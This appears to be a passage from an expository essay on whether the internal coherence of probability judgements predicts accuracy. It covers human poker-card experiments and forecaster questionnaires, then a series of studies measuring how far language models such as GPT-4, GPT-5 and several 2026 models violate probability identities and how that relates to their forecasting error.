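Zhu and colleagues designed their own study to avoid these problems. They asked 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts from an online poker forum how often certain combinations would come up in 1,000 deals of three cards. For example, participants estimated how many deals would contain cards of three different suits, two suits or one. Every deal fits exactly one of these descriptions, so the answers should add up to 1,000. The participants answered three sets of questions about cards and three equivalent sets about coloured balls. Zhu and colleagues compared each person's coherence on one set with their accuracy on another,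 which gave 30 correlations for each group.

| Measure of coherence | Novices | Occasional players | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers add up to 1,000 (significant positive correlations out of 30) | 25 | 16 | 27 |
| No narrower event rated above a broader one (average correlation) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Same answer to equivalent card and ball questions (average correlation) | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

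None of the 90 correlations behind the first row was significantly negative. On the other two measures, only the experts' correlations were clearly above zero. The experts were more coherent and more accurate than everyone else, but poker experience doesn't seem to explain the link between coherence and accuracy. The correlation also appeared among people who had never played, and it barely changed when Zhu and colleagues adjusted for how often people had played in the past year.

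They suggest that the link between coherence and accuracy comes from how many mental samples people draw. In the Bayesian sampler, a person who draws ten cases is more accurate and more coherent than one who draws a single case. When Zhu and colleagues simulated the economists' study with this model, the true correlation was only 0.09, and a study of that size would have detected it 21% of the time. The economists' null result is therefore compatible with either a weak link or no link. Their questions were closer to ordinary forecasting than poker hands are.

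Collins and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical tournament, did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, that measures coherence separately from any forecast. An earlier version, tested on users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, gave separate scores for probabilities with two and with three possible outcomes (Ho and Budescu, 2020, *Developing and validating a method of coherence-based judgment aggregation*). A questionnaire could identify good forecasters before they have made any forecasts, but it relies on coherence being a general skill. The moon-landing data suggest that coherence is partly a sign of knowing the particular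 answer.

### Language models and the price of a violation

Language models are convenient to test because an experimenter can ask each question in a fresh conversation, with no earlier answer for the model to copy. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all from 2023, about 24 pairs of events. Half of the pairs were about English weather. The rest were mostly political, and several came from Costello and Watts's list.

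Zhu and Griffiths calculated the same eight sums as Costello and Watts. As with people, sums with more uncancelled terms were further from zero. Larger language models in each family gave sums closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths note that a judge who always answered 0.5 would produce the same pattern, but the models' answers varied. The results fitted the noise model and the Bayesian sampler equally well, though Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler because they regard training to predict the next word as a kind of Bayesian inference.

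Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether violations predict how well a model forecasts. They wrote ten checks, including the addition identity, and applied them to forecasts of real events. They measured violations in money so that they could compare violations of different rules.

In the betting argument, a bettor could make an unlimited profit by repeating the same four bets. Paleka and colleagues limit the profit by making prices move with each trade. They imagine a market maker who starts by offering the forecaster's probabilities as prices. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to q receives log(q/p) dollars if the statement is true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome.

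For the judge who gave 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the trader's best strategy is to raise the log-odds of A and B, and lower the log-odds of "A and B" and "A or B", all by the same amount, until the prices satisfy the identity. The final prices are about 0.66, 0.56, 0.34 and 0.88, and the trader makes 2.4 cents whatever happens. These prices differ slightly from the set that minimises squared changes, because the logarithm makes it expensive to move prices close to 0 or 1.

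Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent, which is what a trader would make if a model gave 50% to a statement and 60% to its opposite. For four estimates near 50%, an addition score of about 14 points is enough to fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the addition check on 65% of the sets built from prediction-market questions and 57% of those built from news articles. If the scores in the first weather experiment followed a bell curve, at least 60% of people's sets of estimates there would have failed too.

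The addition check was one of the least useful for predicting accuracy. The table shows its correlation with the Brier score across models, alongside the correlation for the check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). The ranges cover the profit measure and an alternative based on random sampling.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition identity | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
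| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The addition identity therefore predicted forecasting ability less well than an unrelated exam did, and the conditional check predicted it better. All of these figures come from a small number of models, and some of the correlation arises because better models do better at most things.

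Constant answers may partly explain the difference. An uninformed model that gives 50% for everything passes the addition check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. But this can't be the whole explanation, because constant answers also pass the check that "A and B" falls within its probability limits, and that check's correlations were between 0.54 and 0.72.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to correct the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program wrote related questions, such as the question's opposite, collected the model's forecasts for all of them, and returned the trader's final price for the original question as the corrected forecast. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. The researchers did not test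 corrections based on the addition identity.

This is consistent with the theorem that correction reduces error, because the theorem covers the total squared error across a set of related questions, and a forecaster usually cares about only one of them. Correcting the judge's 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 raises the estimate for B from 0.5 to 0.55, which improves that estimate only if B turns out to be true.

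### Newer models

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared a version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 with 553 people from Huang and colleagues' experiment. Shortly before the 2020 American election, these people had judged whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states. In November 2025, Imannezhad and colleagues ran GPT-5 once for each person, telling it that person's age, gender, education and state, and asking it to answer as if the result were unknown. GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers.

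| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgements with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgements with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 1 and P(Trump wins) + P(Biden wins) for a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap between 1 and the total for all four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

On the last row, people did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would be off by exactly 1.

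Imannezhad and colleagues do not report the addition score, but GPT-5's fallacies give indirect evidence about it. Its average rates of the conjunction and disjunction fallacies had a correlation of 0.97 across the 553 runs, compared with 0.03 in people. A model that kept close to the addition identity would produce this pattern, because estimates that satisfy the identity can contain a conjunction fallacy only alongside a disjunction fallacy of the same size. But a model that made the probabilities of opposite events add up to 1 would also produce it. For example, "Trump wins Ohio or Biden wins Michigan" is the opposite of "Biden wins Ohio and Trump wins Michigan", so an error on one question would reappear on the other. Imannezhad and colleagues see a resemblance to the 2011 quantum model, which allows both fallacies and links them, but they add that GPT-5's fallacies may be too rare to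 settle the matter.

Later in 2026, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li) tested Jev 1.13, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. The researchers used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked separately for the probability that each label applied and the probability that it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by an average of 0.064. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". The gap between the two methods for Qwen was therefore larger than the gap between Jev and Qwen's stated probabilities.

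Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, an example of subadditivity. Noise that pulls all answers symmetrically towards one half can't explain this, because Jev overrated single labels without underrating their opposites. The noise model gives a total of 1 + d for three parts that cover every possibility, so a total of 1.14 requires a d of 0.14. That much noise would also lower the average answer to "is it not this label?" from 0.67 to 0.62, but Jev's average was still about 0.67.

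Li and colleagues also warn that a system whose answers are close to 0 or 1 has little room to violate a sum rule, so it can look coherent just because it is confident. This applies to GPT-5, which gave Trump a probability more than 80 points higher than Biden's in both Missouri and Montana.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested seven models on a version of the expansion identity that uses conditional probabilities. In one item, a model reads news reports about whether a factory will close, along with each source's record of accuracy. It estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that one of the sources is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The right answers are 0.258 for the source being careful, 0.114 for closure if it is careful, and 0.374 for closure if it is careless. The overall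 chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash measured the gap between each model's direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists when the question is reworded | Correlation of gap with error | Implied figure closer to the truth |
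|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 44% |

The persistent gap is calculated from squares on a subset of the items, so a few large violations can make it bigger than the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from answers that change with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Gemini's gaps vary about as much with the wording, but they centre on values other than zero, so averaging would still leave an inconsistency. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. The two models with the smallest gaps reasoned the least,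 and a model's gap was no smaller on the wordings of a question where it reasoned for longer.

For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. This is partly automatic, because if the direct answer and the implied figure disagree, at least one must be wrong. But a user who doesn't know the truth can still calculate the gap and treat the answer with more caution when it is large.

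Knowing that an answer is suspect does not help much in finding a better one. For every model, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time. When the gap between the two was large, the implied figure was closer in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's. A user would therefore need to test a model on questions with known answers before deciding which figure to believe.
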